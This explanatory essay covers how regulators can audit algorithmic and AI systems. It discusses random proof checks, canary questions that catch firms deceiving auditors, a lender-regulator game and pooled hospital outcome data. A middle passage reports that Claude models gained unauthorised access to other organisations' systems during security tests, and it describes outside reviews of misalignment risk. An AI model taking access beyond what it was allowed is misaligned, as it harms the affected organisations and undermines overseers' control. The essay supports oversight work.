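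A regulator might not need a proof for every answer. Demanding proofs for one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after users had received the answers, would add about 7% to the computing. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of a million answers, a random sample of 1,000 would have an over 99.99% chance of including at least one of them. If it used the cheaper model for only 0.1%, the chance would be 63%. The provider would have to keep enough information to prove any past answer. Committing to the tested model took 39 minutes, so a provider using the same hardware could not commit to every version of a model of that size that updated itself every half hour.

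### What an audit by query alone can miss

An auditor who can only send questions and read answers depends on the firm to answer honestly. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists several known ways to cheat. A firm can present a biased sample, give fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions, or answer auditors differently from ordinary users.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how a firm could deceive an auditor. The firm recognises the auditor's questions and receives them all at once. It computes the real answers, then changes them just enough to look like those of a fair model. Suppose an auditor sends 500 applications from men and 500 from women to a system that screens job applicants, and the rule allows a gap of ten percentage points between their acceptance rates. The system's real answers would accept 250 men and 175 women, a gap of 15 points.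 The firm changes 26 of the women's rejections to acceptances, which reduces the gap to 9.8 points, and passes the audit. It continues to treat real applicants as before.

The auditor can catch this with questions to which it already knows the system's real answers, perhaps from an earlier query through an ordinary user's account. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calls these questions canaries. If the firm changes m of n answers and the auditor knows k of them, the chance that at least one changed answer is among the known ones is about

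1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With 26 changed answers out of 1,000, the auditor has a 41% chance of catching the firm with 20 canaries and about a 94% chance with 100. According to the paper, collecting more canaries is often impractical or too costly. In adaptive systems, a legitimate update may also have changed an answer after the auditor recorded it, so a mismatch is a reason to ask for the version history but does not prove deception.

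*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests a detector trained to recognise dishonest answers. In its experiment, a firm secretly returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the answer while making the deception hard to spot. The researchers trained 1,500 small models with five inputs each, used about 1,050 to train the detector, and tested it on models it had not seen. A regulator would seldom have a thousand comparable hospital scores with known dishonest answers, so it would probably have to simulate them.

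Auditors could also pool their results, which would make it harder for a firm to prepare for each of them. But some auditors might be dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* notes that a cryptographic proof can show that someone combined the results correctly, but not that the results came from the real model.

Even an honest audit covers only the moment when it takes place. If an auditor tests the hospital score on one random day in each 90-day quarter, and a faulty version is in use for 30 of those days, the auditor has a one in three chance of testing that version. A firm that knows the date in advance can reduce that chance to zero. Frequent small tests that look like ordinary traffic are therefore better than one large announced test, and a complete log of the system's answers to real users is better still.

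### When to set a rule and when to check it

A regulator doesn't have the resources to do all of this for every product. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) separate the choice of which stage a rule applies to from the choice of when to check compliance. A rule can apply to what happens before training, to the trained model before release, or to the results in use, and the regulator can check compliance after that stage has passed. For example, a hospital score might have to pass a test before release, but the regulator might examine that test only after patients have been harmed.

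The model has a lender and a regulator. The lender chooses between a risky rule that gives many people loans and a conservative rule that gives loans only to very safe borrowers. Neither the lender nor the regulator favours a third rule, which is imprecise. After the lender chooses, the economy does well or badly.

| | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Risky rule: lender's profit | 6 | 2 |
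| Risky rule: regulator's benefit | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative rule: lender's profit | 4 | 1 |
| Conservative rule: regulator's benefit | 2 | 2 |

A quarter of the time, the lender's training data show that the economy is certain to be bad. Otherwise, the economy has a two-thirds chance of being good. The lender always prefers the risky rule. The regulator prefers it only when the data don't show that the economy will be bad, because the risky rule's expected benefit is then 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 1 = 3, compared with 2 from the conservative rule.

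Examining the trained model and its data costs the regulator c, which lies between 0 and 3. Checking the results costs nothing.

| What the regulator does | Regulator's expected benefit | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Bans the risky rule in advance | 2 | 2.5 |
| Penalises every bad outcome heavily | 2 | 2.5 |
| Examines every model before release | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
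| Examines the model only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

Examining models only after bad outcomes works best here. The lender knows it will have to justify the risky rule if the outcome is bad, so it uses that rule only when the data are promising. The regulator pays for an examination only a quarter of the time.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. Both sides know all the probabilities, and the regulator can tell exactly which model the lender used and what its data showed. The regulator also commits to examining the model after every bad outcome. Without that commitment, a regulator short of money would be tempted to skip the examinations, because a lender that follows the rule always passes them. A lender that expected this would go back to the risky rule.

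The heavy penalty is also a weak alternative to compare with examination. It reduces the lender's profit to −6, which deters the lender from using the risky rule even when the data are promising. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a lighter penalty, which reduces profit only to zero, would lead the lender to make the regulator's preferred choice in this example without any examination. They reply that a light penalty may fail if the economy can still turn out well after discouraging data, since the lender may then use the risky rule anyway.

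For the hospital score, the regulator could let the provider install updates and examine the tests behind them only if sensitivity fell. This would save money, but only if a bad outcome were visible. One hospital needs about 49 weeks to detect a five-point fall reliably, and patients are harmed in the meantime. The regulator would also have to examine some updates at random, and the provider would have to preserve what it knew at the time, for which it could also use a tamper-evident log. Gillis and colleagues cite Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, which already lets authorities evaluate a system in use against any of the Act's obligations.

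Their chapter also covers regulators who can see only a simplified description of a complex model. If the description doesn't distinguish the risky rule from the conservative one, they can't regulate effectively. Overall accuracy would therefore be a poor description of the hospital score. Only 2% of patients deteriorate, and a version that misses ten more of them would have the same accuracy as one that sends ten more false alerts.

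### Self-checks and inspection

Firms, inspectors and outside bodies that collect results from many users each see different things.

| | Self-checks | Inspection | Outside surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker sees | All the firm's data | Whatever the firm has to open | Results from many users |
| Timing | Continuous | At intervals | Continuous, once outcomes are known |
| Main weakness | The firm judges itself | The system can change between visits | Worse results may not reveal their cause |

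Even a firm that looks hard for its own failures can miss relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator of AI risks, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that contained a fourth incident.

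Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The search was thorough, but the company's own model did the reviewing, and the first scan had excluded about 472 million transcripts. An outsider who read 3,000 of the excluded transcripts at random and found nothing could conclude only that fewer than about 470,000 of them contained an incident. A regulator could therefore use random sampling to check for common violations, but would probably miss rare disasters.

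METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much the terms of outside access can vary. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers saw some non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed a later report for METR, focusing on the risk that models would pursue aims their developers did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They saw the internal version of the report but had no wider access, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only this access can judge a company's argument but can't check whether the monitoring it describes is running.

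Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers would not know about a review that a company had vetoed.

Akinai (2026), in the Japanese news report *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Internal Access*, describes an arrangement announced on 15 October. Six METR staff get nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's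 early warning threshold. A regulator could require access on similar terms by law, so that inspection would not depend on a company's invitation.

### Outcome data from many hospitals

Regulators need data on what happened to patients, which a firm's records and inspections can't replace. They have traditionally relied on reports of adverse events, which work best when a device fails visibly. These reports seldom reveal a gradual fall in sensitivity, because staff can't tell the additional misses from the usual ones. The number of reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how many patients the device served, since five reports could mean a serious fault in a rarely used device or an excellent record in a widely used one.

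A hospital holds the patient outcomes that would reveal a decline in its system's performance, but the regulator usually has no access to them. Even the hospital may not know if a patient deteriorates after moving to another hospital. A lender can see who repaid a loan, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The FDA has begun to address this through a contract with ECRI, which Schabacker announced on 18 November 2026. ECRI will help develop a way of evaluating AI-enabled devices in real use. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build it, and that the aim is to measure performance over time where clinicians use the devices. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals, and the details come only from those remarks. ECRI has also extended its reporting network to AI and begun to receive reports. Like other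 reporting networks, it will miss errors that nobody notices, so the measurement project is potentially more valuable.

By pooling their outcomes, ten hospitals like the invented one could detect a five-point fall in sensitivity in about five weeks. If the fault affected only one of them, that hospital would still need most of a year to detect it. The hospitals would also have to record deterioration in the same way and report which version of the score they were using. Otherwise, a difference between sites could be mistaken for a decline.

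Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, observes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. He argues that patients and developers will benefit only if the monitoring is enforced by regulators and properly funded. A hospital that shares its outcomes pays to prepare them, while much of the benefit goes to patients elsewhere. A voluntary network may therefore attract mainly large hospitals with good data systems, and problems at smaller ones could remain hidden. Regulators could reduce this bias by paying hospitals to take part and choosing some of them at random.
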